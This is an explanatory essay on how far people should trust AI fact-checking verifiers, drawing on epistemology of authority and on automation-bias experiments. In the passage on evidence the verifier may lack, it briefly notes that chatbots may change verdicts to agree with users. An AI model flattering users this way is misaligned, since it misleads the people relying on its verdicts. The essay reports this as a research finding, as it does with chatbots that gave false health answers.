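Chatbots that search the web may also read the same page. If ten news sites have copied one mistaken report about the library, two chatbots could cite different sites and still both be relying on that report. These studies didn't test chatbots with live web search, so they don't show how much this matters in practice. Grok and Perplexity disagreed often enough in 2025 to show that chatbots with web search don't always reach the same verdict.

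Sources can also depend on each other without any contact. In Barnett's example, millions of people judge a chick's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. Even if everyone discovered the method separately and always applies it correctly, their unanimous verdict is only 90% likely to be right, because they are all wrong about the same birds. Language models may share methods in the same way. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists shared bias, memorized rules of thumb and a preference for answers in certain positions among the reasons why models can agree on something false. On the pairs that all nine models got wrong in Kohli's test, about half of the mistakes came from seeing a contradiction where most people saw none, which would lead a claim checker to raise false alarms.

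Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also makes. Flaws in the tests could explain part of this pattern, since accurate models will tend to be marked wrong together when the answer key is wrong.

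### Which second opinion adds the most

The best second opinion comes from a source that is unlikely to have made the first one's mistake. For the library post, that means the council's notice or a phone call to a branch, since neither depends on how a language model read the news. Another person can also help if she doesn't get her answer from the same chatbot. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were much more independent than the models, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes.

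If the only option is another AI verifier, its accuracy probably matters more than which company made it. Gorbett and colleagues also tried reading verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their answers. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

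In the running example, with a correlation of 0.36, a claim is 51% likely to be false when both X and Y flag it, given the 5% base rate. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 raises that probability to 57%. Halving Y's error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 raises it to 62%. A reader who knows that Y is more accurate should probably ask Y first.

She can also ask one verifier about a claim and then, in a new conversation, about its opposite. If it agrees both that every library in the city has closed and that at least one is open, it must be wrong about one of them, so she can tell it is unreliable on this question without knowing which answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used this check. With the tendency to say yes removed, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted. It can't catch a verifier that is consistently wrong, which would call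 the false statement true and the true one false.

When verifiers disagree, you have a good reason to look at the evidence yourself. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but voting often failed to select it.

Suppose three chatbots tell someone that a weedkiller causes asthma, a claim she can't check with a phone call. She should find out what each chatbot relied on, because three answers drawn from the same review article deserve little more weight than one. A public health agency that has examined the original studies could add much more, unless all three chatbots were repeating that agency.

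## Should a reliable verifier's verdict replace your own judgment?

Suppose Amina, who kept a year of notes on her verifier, also wrote down her own first guess about each claim. The notes show that the verifier is right about local politics 90% of the time and she is right 60% of the time. Now the verifier rates a local politics post as true, but she thinks it is false. Some philosophers hold that she should adopt the verdict and give her own reasons no weight. Others hold that she should weigh the verdict together with her reasons, even if the verdict nearly always outweighs them.

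### Preemption and the track-record argument

The political philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority gives people reasons that replace their own. Philosophers call this replacement preemption, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from actions to beliefs in 2012. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver knows she is late, but she stops because the law requires it, without weighing the law against her lateness. Similarly, Amina would keep her reasons for doubting the post but wouldn't use them to decide whether it is true.

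Zagzebski allows Amina to replace her own judgment with a source's if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the source than by working out the answer herself. According to a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

Rico Hauswald has since redefined authority so that AI systems clearly qualify. In Bell's summary, an authority is anything that provides indicators of truth strong enough that a person should adopt the belief they suggest. Bell objects that tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees. The word may have become too broad, but Amina still needs to know how to treat a reliable source, whatever we call it. Calling an AI an authority also doesn't commit anyone to preemption. Hauswald (2018), in *Epistemic Deference*, argues against Zagzebski that laypeople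 should take an active and critical stance toward authorities.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose Amina and the verifier make their errors independently. Out of 100 claims, we would expect these results:

| | Verifier right | Verifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amina right | 54 | 6 |
| Amina wrong | 36 | 4 |

Amina and the verifier disagree about 42 claims, and the verifier is right about 36 of them. If Amina always defers, she will be right about 90 claims. If she sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she will gain 3 correct answers and lose 18, which leaves her with 75. Raz concluded that a person can match an authority's performance only by letting its judgment preempt her own.

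Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. Someone who occasionally follows her own judgment over the verifier's, without a special reason to do so in those cases, loses accuracy in much the same way.

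Arnon Keren instead defends preemption by appealing to what trust involves. When someone tells us something, he argues, they invite us to lower our guard, and we haven't accepted the invitation if we keep weighing our own reasons as a precaution. Jäger (2022), in the survey *Epistemic Authority*, replies that trust comes in degrees and that we can lower our guard without dropping it entirely. Keren's argument is also harder to apply to chatbots, since philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can tell anyone anything.

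### Weighing the verdict with your own reasons

On the total evidence view, a verdict is one piece of evidence among others, though it may be a very weighty one. Lackey compares experts to expert witnesses, who advise jurors but don't dictate what they should believe. Jäger and Katherine Dormandy defend related views. Lange (2025) applies the idea to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, arguing that a person should integrate an AI system's output with her own reasons.

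Amina can use the odds form of Bayes' rule to weigh the verifier's verdict against her own. Suppose half the claims she checks are false, and she and the verifier are each as accurate on true claims as on false ones. The verifier's verdict favors its answer by 9 to 1, and her opinion favors the opposite answer by 1.5 to 1. Dividing 9 by 1.5 gives odds of 6 to 1 that the verifier is right, or about 86%. If they had agreed, the odds that they were right would have been 13.5 to 1, or about 93%.

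Amina should therefore accept the verdict on either view. Under preemption, however, she would be 90% confident in it whether or not she had disagreed. That figure is correct on average, but the verdicts she disagrees with are less likely to be right than those she agrees with. If she tells her neighbors about a verdict only when she is at least 88% sure of it, she would pass on every verdict under preemption, but only those that match her own opinion if she weighs the evidence.

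Lackey points out that people could do just as well as the rats if they always followed the authority because its word outweighed their other reasons. The track-record argument therefore supports choosing the authority's answer, but it doesn't show that the other reasons should count for nothing.

Preemptionists reply that counting a person's own reasons would often mean counting the same evidence twice. If everything Amina knows about the post comes from a newspaper report that the verifier also retrieved and weighed correctly, her opinion adds nothing, and 90% is the right figure even when she and the verifier disagree. Jäger responds that learning that an expert shares your belief, partly for the same reason, is a further fact that could add support. That seems right when agreement makes a mistake less likely, as when two people add up the same bill. But it can't justify treating Amina's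 reading of the report as a second, independent source. How much the two views differ in practice therefore depends on how much of a person's evidence the verifier already has.

### When you saw it yourself

Now suppose the post is about a council meeting that Amina attended, and that she is 95% reliable about what she saw there. If the verifier is still 90% reliable and they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 that she is right, so she should trust her own view, though with only about 68% confidence.

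| Case | Confidence in the verdict under preemption | Confidence in the verdict on the total evidence view |
|---|---|---|
| Amina and the verifier agree | 90% | 93% |
| They disagree about an ordinary claim | 90% | 86% |
| They disagree about something she witnessed | 90% | 32% |

Lackey argues that some policies are better than always deferring to an authority, such as deferring unless you know it is wrong or find its answer highly doubtful. But these policies work only if you can pick out the right exceptions. When Amina and the verifier disagree about an ordinary claim, the verifier is right six times as often as she is. Overruling it when she feels certain would help only if she were more than six times as likely to feel certain when she is right as when she is wrong.

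For example, across 1,000 ordinary claims, Amina would be right in 60 of her disagreements with the verifier and wrong in 360. Suppose she feels certain in half of the 60 and in 5% of the 360. If she overrides the verifier whenever she feels certain, she will gain 30 correct answers and lose 18. If she instead feels certain in 10% of the 360, she will lose 36, and she would do better to defer every time.

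Preemptionists can allow Amina to rely on what she saw at the meeting. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann limits preemption to reasons that fall within the expert's domain and that the layperson has no cause to think the expert missed. He defines domains by method as well as by subject. An astrophysicist is better than a layperson at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing whether it has appeared. Similarly, a doctor can't overrule a patient's sense that she is in pain.

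Jan Constantin and Grundmann give a similar reply, that a question is no longer in the expert's domain once a layperson can check the prediction with a method at least as good as the expert's. Jäger finds it odd that an astronomer would then lose her authority over the comet even when the layperson looked up and found that she was right. Still, someone who accepts these limits on preemption would give Amina the same advice as someone who weighs the evidence.

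### Evidence the verifier may not have

Even an excellent authority can be unaware of something a layperson knows. Jäger recounts a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński about training as a pilot. Bocheński calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and took off without giving reasons. Bocheński followed him without learning whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind Bocheński's plan.

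Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat* that an authority's belief usually gives a layperson reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated her evidence, and that she should then stop relying on that evidence directly. Grundmann compares this to learning that a red lamp is lighting some objects that look red. However vivid the red is, it no longer shows anything about the objects' color. The argument depends on the authority having the layperson's evidence. That is a reasonable assumption about a physicist and a pupil's everyday observations, but much less reasonable about a chatbot that has seen a post and a few search results.

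Lange thinks that opacity makes the problem worse, because people who know that an AI system performs well may wrongly assume that it has taken their reasons into account. This is plausible for a verifier that returns only a label. A chatbot user can supply the missing evidence and ask again, as Lange also suggests, whereas Bocheński couldn't once his instructor had taken off. But a changed verdict may just reflect the chatbot's tendency to agree with users. The user should therefore describe the evidence neutrally, in a new conversation, without saying which answer they prefer.

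Verdicts that seem absurd raise a related problem. Zagzebski imagines a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey asks how the advice could strike the patient as absurd if the doctor's authority means her other reasons no longer count. Grundmann answers that she still has those reasons, so they can affect how the advice seems to her. But he agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's solution fails, because if the doctor's authority deprives those reasons of weight, they can't justify rejecting that authority.

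Grundmann adds that some absurd-sounding claims are true. If you tie a rope tightly around the equator and then add 12 meters to it, it can sit about 1.9 meters above the ground all the way around. Most people expect almost no gap. He would let laypeople reject an expert's claim only for reasons outside the expert's domain, such as a logical contradiction or the fact that nobody could swallow so many pills.

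That restriction is hard to apply to a general-purpose verifier. If its domain is everything people ask it about, hardly any of the user's own knowledge lies outside. The total evidence view is easier to apply. If Amina is 99.9% sure that her city has a mayor, a contrary verdict from a verifier that is right 90% of the time should leave her about 99% sure.

### Trusting the wrong source

Lackey also objects that preemption could make the beliefs of irrational communities rational. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that she will do better by believing what the group teaches than by thinking for herself, because the group has shaped the beliefs on which she bases that judgment. A person who tests verifiers against a partisan website is in a similar position.

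Jäger replies that the objection fails if an authority must actually be in a better position to know, since racist leaders aren't. He accepts that this doesn't help people who choose the wrong authorities. Similarly, deferring only to reliable verifiers is a good rule, but Ben has no way to follow it because he never checks his verifier.

Independent thinking has its own risks. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021) argues that letting laypeople think critically without restriction helps conspiracy theories spread and undermines trust in experts. Weighing the evidence may not help the person raised among white supremacists either, because most of her other evidence comes from the same people.

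The stronger part of Lackey's objection is that preemption would also keep new evidence from counting, so that nothing could correct a belief once a person had accepted it. Preemptionists can avoid this by separating the question of what to believe from the question of whether to trust the verifier. Amina might let the verifier settle whether the library is closed, but still use what she later finds there to decide whether the verifier deserves her trust. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann similarly aims to respect experts' authority while still letting laypeople scrutinize them.

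Lange believes AI makes bad trust harder to escape. Automated systems can shape what people see, often invisibly, and they don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might reveal a weak human source. Chatbots sometimes reveal their unreliability by contradicting themselves, but users have to look for the contradictions, so Lange's concern is strongest for people who use one verifier and never test it. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns that people who rely mainly on AI to resist misinformation risk becoming overconfident in fallible authorities, and it favors open argument between humans.

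### Losing your own grounds

Suppose Amina believes a library is open because she has read the council's notice, and the verifier agrees. Under preemption, she should now base her belief only on the verdict. Jäger and Dormandy object that she would stop using a good reason without having found anything wrong with it. A belief that also rested on the notice would still have support if the verifier later turned out to be faulty.

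Zagzebski says that preempted reasons don't disappear, so Amina could go back to the notice, though not to evidence she had never gathered. Lackey argues that people who rely completely on an authority have little reason to look for other evidence or hear opposing views, so they may have almost nothing to go on if they come to reject that authority.

Lange thinks this objection is more serious for AI because we can usually reconstruct a human expert's reasoning, at least in part, whereas an opaque system may return only an answer. An image detector that gives only a score is one example. A chatbot that links to the council's notice gives Amina new grounds, provided she reads it. The chatbot's own explanation would give her weaker grounds than the notice.

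### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange proposes that people should defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of these cases:

1. **Domain mismatch:** the claim lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
2. **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
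4. **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This rule is closer to preemption than Lange's general view suggests. If none of the four applies, the user defers, and the rule leaves open whether her own opinion should lower her confidence from 90% to 86%. Grundmann's limited form of preemption would give the same answer in many cases.

A layperson would struggle to apply the rule about domains to a chatbot, because chatbots don't come with a list of subjects they have passed tests on. If she followed the rule strictly, she couldn't defer to a chatbot on most local claims, because researchers have hardly tested them. She can at least recognize some kinds of claims that verifiers often get wrong, such as the origin of a war photograph.

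A loss of reliability is harder to spot. A verifier that is right 90% of the time still makes many errors, so a few embarrassing examples in the news don't show that it has become unreliable. Amina could find a pattern in her records if she kept them up to date.

A user can easily find disagreement by asking a second verifier, but she also has to judge whether it is as reliable as the first. Suppose the two make independent errors and half of the claims she checks are false. If both are right 90% of the time, each has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. If the second is right only 70% of the time, the first still has about a 79% chance. Suspending judgment after every disagreement would therefore mean ignoring some verdicts that are probably right.

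You can most easily tell that you have evidence the verifier lacks when that evidence is private. Amina knows that the verifier has no access to what she saw at an unrecorded meeting. If her evidence is an article she found online, she may not be able to tell whether the verifier retrieved it and gave it little weight for a good reason. People who believe conspiracy theories also often think they have evidence the experts ignored.

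*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something on its authority, which makes any of these tests harder to use. If Amina rejects a verifier whenever it contradicts her, she isn't deferring to it, but if she never lets a verdict count against it, she won't notice when it fails. She can reduce the tension by judging the verifier mainly on its verdicts about other claims that she has since been able to check.

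Lange concedes that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect problems. He thinks some medical imaging systems come close, because they have a narrow task, rigorous clinical validation and doctors who can question unusual results.

Most people who ask a chatbot about a post are also less certain of the chatbot's reliability than Amina is. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time thinks the verifier is equally likely to be 90% or 60% reliable. She should then treat its verdict like one from a source that is right 75% of the time. If the verdict contradicts her own judgment, she should be 67% confident in it, compared with 86% if she knew the verifier was 90% reliable. She still has reason to prefer its answer, but much less reason to stop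 looking for other evidence.

### What deference cannot give

A correct verdict can leave a person unable to explain why the claim is false. Jäger describes understanding as a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, including which reasons matter and how much. He points out that good teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, not to replace those reasons with the teacher's opinion. Someone can help with this without knowing the answer, as Socrates did.

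Lackey illustrates the difference with an oncologist, Matilda. A trusted colleague tells her that a patient has pancreatic cancer but has no time to describe the test results. Matilda may know the diagnosis from her colleague's word, but Lackey argues that she shouldn't simply assert it to the patient as his expert, because she can't answer his questions about the diagnosis. A fact-checker who publishes "false" based only on a verifier's verdict would have the same problem.

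Regular deference could also weaken the skills people need to notice errors. Lange worries that specialists who always accept an AI system's output will lose the ability to challenge it, and sees this as a reason for them to keep using their own judgment. A fact-checker could do this without overriding the system by writing down her own assessment before seeing the verdict, then investigating the cases where the two differ.

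Lackey suggests that people can choose advisers partly by how clearly they explain things, even when they can't tell who is more reliable. This is risky with chatbots, which can explain a mistake as clearly as a fact. An explanation is more useful if it points to something the reader can check. Suppose the library post is false because the branches are closed only for repairs. A reader who has seen this in the council's notice can explain the locked doors to a neighbor, and may recognize the same confusion in a similar rumor about the swimming pool. The verdict "false" alone would have given her the right belief about the libraries but wouldn't have helped her judge the rumor about the pool.

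## When do people follow a verifier that is wrong?

A verifier that is right 90% of the time still gives Amina a wrong verdict on about one claim in ten. Psychologists studied how people handle such errors long before chatbots existed, often by testing pilots. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of other available evidence.

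### Automation bias in the cockpit

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which trusting the automation was sometimes a mistake. Around the same time, Raja Parasuraman was studying complacency, in which people who monitor a usually reliable system stop watching it closely.

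In *Automation*, a NASA report, Skitka tested 80 students on a simple flight simulation. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching some gauges and a map, and 100 events over eight sessions required them to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

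The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Over all 100 events, though, students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed, so the failures alone are a misleading basis for deciding whether to use the aid.

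The students thought the aid was fallible. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Many still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did telling people they must verify the aid's instructions or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. A note under a chatbot's answers saying that it can make mistakes may therefore do little good.

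### Following bad advice and trusting silence

Skitka distinguishes two errors that automation bias can produce. People make an error of commission when they follow automated advice without checking it against other available information, or even when that information contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it.

Errors of commission and omission are mistakes by the user, whereas false alarms and misses are mistakes by the verifier. A reader makes an error of commission if they believe a chatbot that calls the false library post true, even though they have the council's notice open in another tab. Errors of omission are more likely with automatic labels, because a reader may take the lack of a warning as a sign that a post is true.

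The fewer posts a platform checks, the less the lack of a warning should reassure a reader. Suppose 5% of posts are false, and a verifier flags 90% of the false posts it checks and 10% of the true ones. If it checks every post, about 0.6% of the unflagged posts are false, but if it checks only one in ten, about 4.6% are, which is close to the 5% for all posts.

People can also trust a verifier too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of how people check articles that contain data, one participant stopped using an automatic checker for the rest of the session after a single wrong verdict. Across the study, the tool was right in 44 of the 45 cases where a claim was accurate, so the participant may have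 missed some good advice. But the tool recognized misleading claims in only 12 of 29 cases, while participants recognized them in 15, so abandoning it did little harm for those claims.

### Two measures of reliance

How much people say they trust a system is a poor measure of whether they use it well. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the AI more tended to follow it more often, but their self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. How often people follow the AI also doesn't show whether they follow it when it is right.

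*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two behavioral measures of reliance. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

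Suppose a user judges 100 claims as true or false, sees a verifier's verdicts and then gives her final answers:

| First answers | Claims | User right at first | User right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Only the verifier right | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Only the user right | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 79 |

Her relative AI reliance is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. She usually accepted the verifier's verdict when she was right and it was wrong, but her accuracy rose from 55% to 79%. If she had accepted every verdict, her self-reliance would have been zero and her accuracy 85%. A user with low self-reliance can therefore get good results if the verifier is seldom wrong when the user is right.

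The two measures together also show how well she can tell right verdicts from wrong ones. When she and the verifier disagreed, she switched to its answer 75% of the time if it was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong. Her scores are therefore 75% for switching when it was right and 40% for not switching when it was wrong, which add up to 115%. Someone who couldn't tell the difference would switch equally often in both cases, and their scores would add up to 100%, so she has some ability to tell, but not much.

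A change that improves one score can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) who got advice without explanations overrode it in 40% of the cases where it was wrong, so our imaginary user's 40% is not unusually low.

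### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

The best-known experiment on AI fact-checks tested ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the headlines of 40 real political news stories, half of them true and half false. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw the model's verdict under every headline, a third could click to reveal the same verdicts, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by a person.

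ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true, four false and 13 unsure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts its accuracy at 52% if an unsure verdict counts as wrong.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Among participants who had to see ChatGPT's verdicts, discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by about 18 points. That comparison favors the humans, because their fact-checks stated the correct answer every time and ChatGPT's did not. The researchers also collected the human fact-check data a year or more after the rest.

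The overall result hides two harmful effects. Belief fell by 12.75 percentage points for the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false, and rose by 9.12 points for the two false headlines that it was unsure about. Because each group had so few headlines, the sizes of these effects might be quite different for other news.

People may read "It is possible, but I have no information about this" as mild support for a claim. Of the 15 headlines this model was unsure about, 13 were true, so someone who knew this could reasonably have become more confident in a headline after an unsure verdict. But participants had no way to know it, and DeVerna and colleagues report no similar rise in belief for the 13 true headlines.

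Following ChatGPT's "false" verdicts would also have worked fairly well, since 18 of the 22 were correct. A participant who disbelieved every headline it called false and believed all the rest would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%. But participants' belief in the false headlines that ChatGPT correctly identified didn't fall significantly, perhaps because many of them already doubted those headlines. The disappointing overall result may therefore have arisen because participants relied too little on correct verdicts as well as too much on wrong ones.

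Among participants who could choose whether to see the verdicts, about half opened nearly all the fact-checks and the other half opened only a few. Participants were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false if they had opened the fact-check than if they hadn't.

People in the group that had a choice may have opened fact-checks mostly for headlines they already believed, and then ignored the answer, so this result doesn't show that reading "false" made them believe the headlines. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that some wanted to confirm their opinion or to see whether the AI was wrong. Differences between the control group and the group that had to see the verdicts do show what the verdicts caused, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. But people who tag Grok choose when to ask, so an experiment that forces verdicts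 on everyone may be a better guide to automatic labels than to chatbots.

### A good model and a bad one

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the AI's accuracy in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*. In three experiments, online workers judged difficult health headlines, of which people typically got only 50% to 60% right without help. Beside each headline, the workers saw earlier participants' opinions and one from a supposed health expert, which the researchers had made up. Some also saw an AI's prediction of whether the headline was true.

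An AI that was always right helped people considerably, even when the expert contradicted it. In the third experiment, a group that saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time was still more accurate than without AI, but a group that saw predictions from a model that was right 55% of the time did not benefit.

Participants couldn't tell which predictions to believe. The better model improved their discernment by about 0.73 standard deviations when it was right and reduced it by about 0.76 when it was wrong. They benefited overall only because this model was right far more often than wrong. The worse model influenced them at least as strongly, improving discernment by 0.86 when it was right and reducing it by 1.09 when it was wrong.

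This looks very much like blind trust. That is unsurprising, because participants learned the correct answers only after they had finished, and Jones and colleagues found similar results when people got no feedback.

The AI also influenced people more than the expert did in all three experiments. The gap was smaller when the researchers said they had verified the expert's qualifications. Giving the AI more weight was the better choice here, because the made-up experts paired with the perfect AI were wrong half the time. But participants couldn't know that either, and giving an AI more weight than a real specialist could do harm.

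### When checking takes effort

People sometimes follow wrong advice even when the evidence is on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favorably. The findings in the original paper are more complicated.

In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed each participant ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly found in it, though the researchers had chosen the figures. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. Half of them also had to enter the right value whenever they said it was wrong.

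Participants who had to enter the right value made fewer corrections and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so the extra work didn't make them less accurate overall. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct for some people and all wrong for others. Nobody told participants which suggestions were wrong, so a bad start could affect their trust only if they noticed the errors themselves.

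Participants caught 82% of wrong or misspelled values, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Similarly, a reader checking a chatbot's answer can probably spot a wrong date in the council's notice, but may not see that a medical study doesn't support the chatbot's conclusion.

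Beck and colleagues also had survey answers about AI from 1,230 of the participants. Those with more negative views caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, which favored skeptics, so they may not do better when most suggestions are correct.

Suppose a skeptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions but also rejects 20% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 10%. If four out of seven suggestions are wrong, the skeptic is right about 74% of the time and the enthusiast about 73%. If only one in ten is wrong, the skeptic is right 79% of the time and the enthusiast 87%. The right amount of skepticism depends on how reliable the system is, which people can't tell from their general attitude toward AI.

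An easy-to-read second opinion doesn't necessarily help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked an AI's answers about documents. Those who saw a language model's explanation of whether the document supported an answer worked quickly, but they relied on the explanation too much and became less accurate. Those who saw relevant passages from the document also worked faster than people with only the full text, and did work of comparable quality.

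### Experts are harder to mislead

Many of these participants were online workers with little at stake. Their results may exaggerate the problem, because people paid by the task have a reason to accept the AI's answer and move on. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts do tasks that match their real work.

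Experts also sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumor cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate.

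That figure can't be compared directly with the 40% self-reliance of the user in the table, though it looks much better. She was right when the verifier was wrong on only 10 of her 100 claims, and she abandoned her correct answer on 6 of those. Her result could be reported as a 6% error rate across all her claims, or as 60% of the claims where she should have kept her answer.

Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct estimates more often, but the estimates they switched to were further from the truth. Experts with more experience or more confidence in their unaided work relied on the AI less. A professional fact-checker might resist bad verdicts for similar reasons, though Rosbach and colleagues studied only one medical task. Someone asking about a weedkiller she knows nothing about lacks that experience and has little reason for confidence.

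### Tone and party

A friendly manner can make a chatbot's false answers more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a health assistant. Each person asked it one question and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational chatbot more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

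Liao and Sundar also tested ways to prompt people to check. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of the participants who could choose whether to verify the answer did so, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

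Every answer in the experiment was false, so less trust was always an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the buttons would help people believe correct answers or just make them doubt everything. Like Skitka's "Verify" message, it does suggest that reminding people to check is less effective than getting them to check.

Party loyalty can instead make people reject a correct verdict. The University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online* summarizes an experiment by Won-Ki Moon and Lee Ann Kahlor. Participants read a false post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that criticized either Democrats or Republicans, then a fact-check that refuted it, citing either human scientists or an AI. Their ratings of the fact-check's credibility depended on which party the post had criticized, but this partisan bias was weaker when the fact-check cited an AI. Participants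 also put less trust in stories that favored their own party after an AI had refuted those stories.

This could be an advantage for AI verifiers, because people often dismiss corrections they think come from the other side. However, the fact-checks in this experiment were correct. If an AI wrongly refuted a true story, weaker partisan resistance could make people more likely to believe the mistake. The advantage may also depend on the AI having no political reputation, since Republicans and Democrats in Renault and colleagues' survey responded differently to fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them.

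Tone, the effort of checking, party affiliation and general attitudes to AI can all change how much someone trusts a verdict without making it more likely to be true. A warm answer about ginger is no better supported than a curt one, and a claim isn't more accurate because checking it would take ten minutes. Amina has better reasons for trusting her verifier, because those reasons would change if it began to fail. The same is true of a reader who opens the cited notice and finds the chatbot's claim in it.

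### When it is reasonable to be wrong

People can follow a wrong verdict without reasoning badly. Amina, for example, usually does best to defer to her verifier on ordinary local claims, even though her relative self-reliance will be zero if she always defers.

Her decision should therefore be judged in light of what she knew when she made it. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew were always accurate, so following the aid against the gauges was unreasonable even though the aid was usually right. Beck and colleagues' participants could see the table that contained the answer. A person who overlooked two swapped digits in the table could have caught them with a little more care, while one who didn't understand the accounting rules may have had no good way to spot the error.

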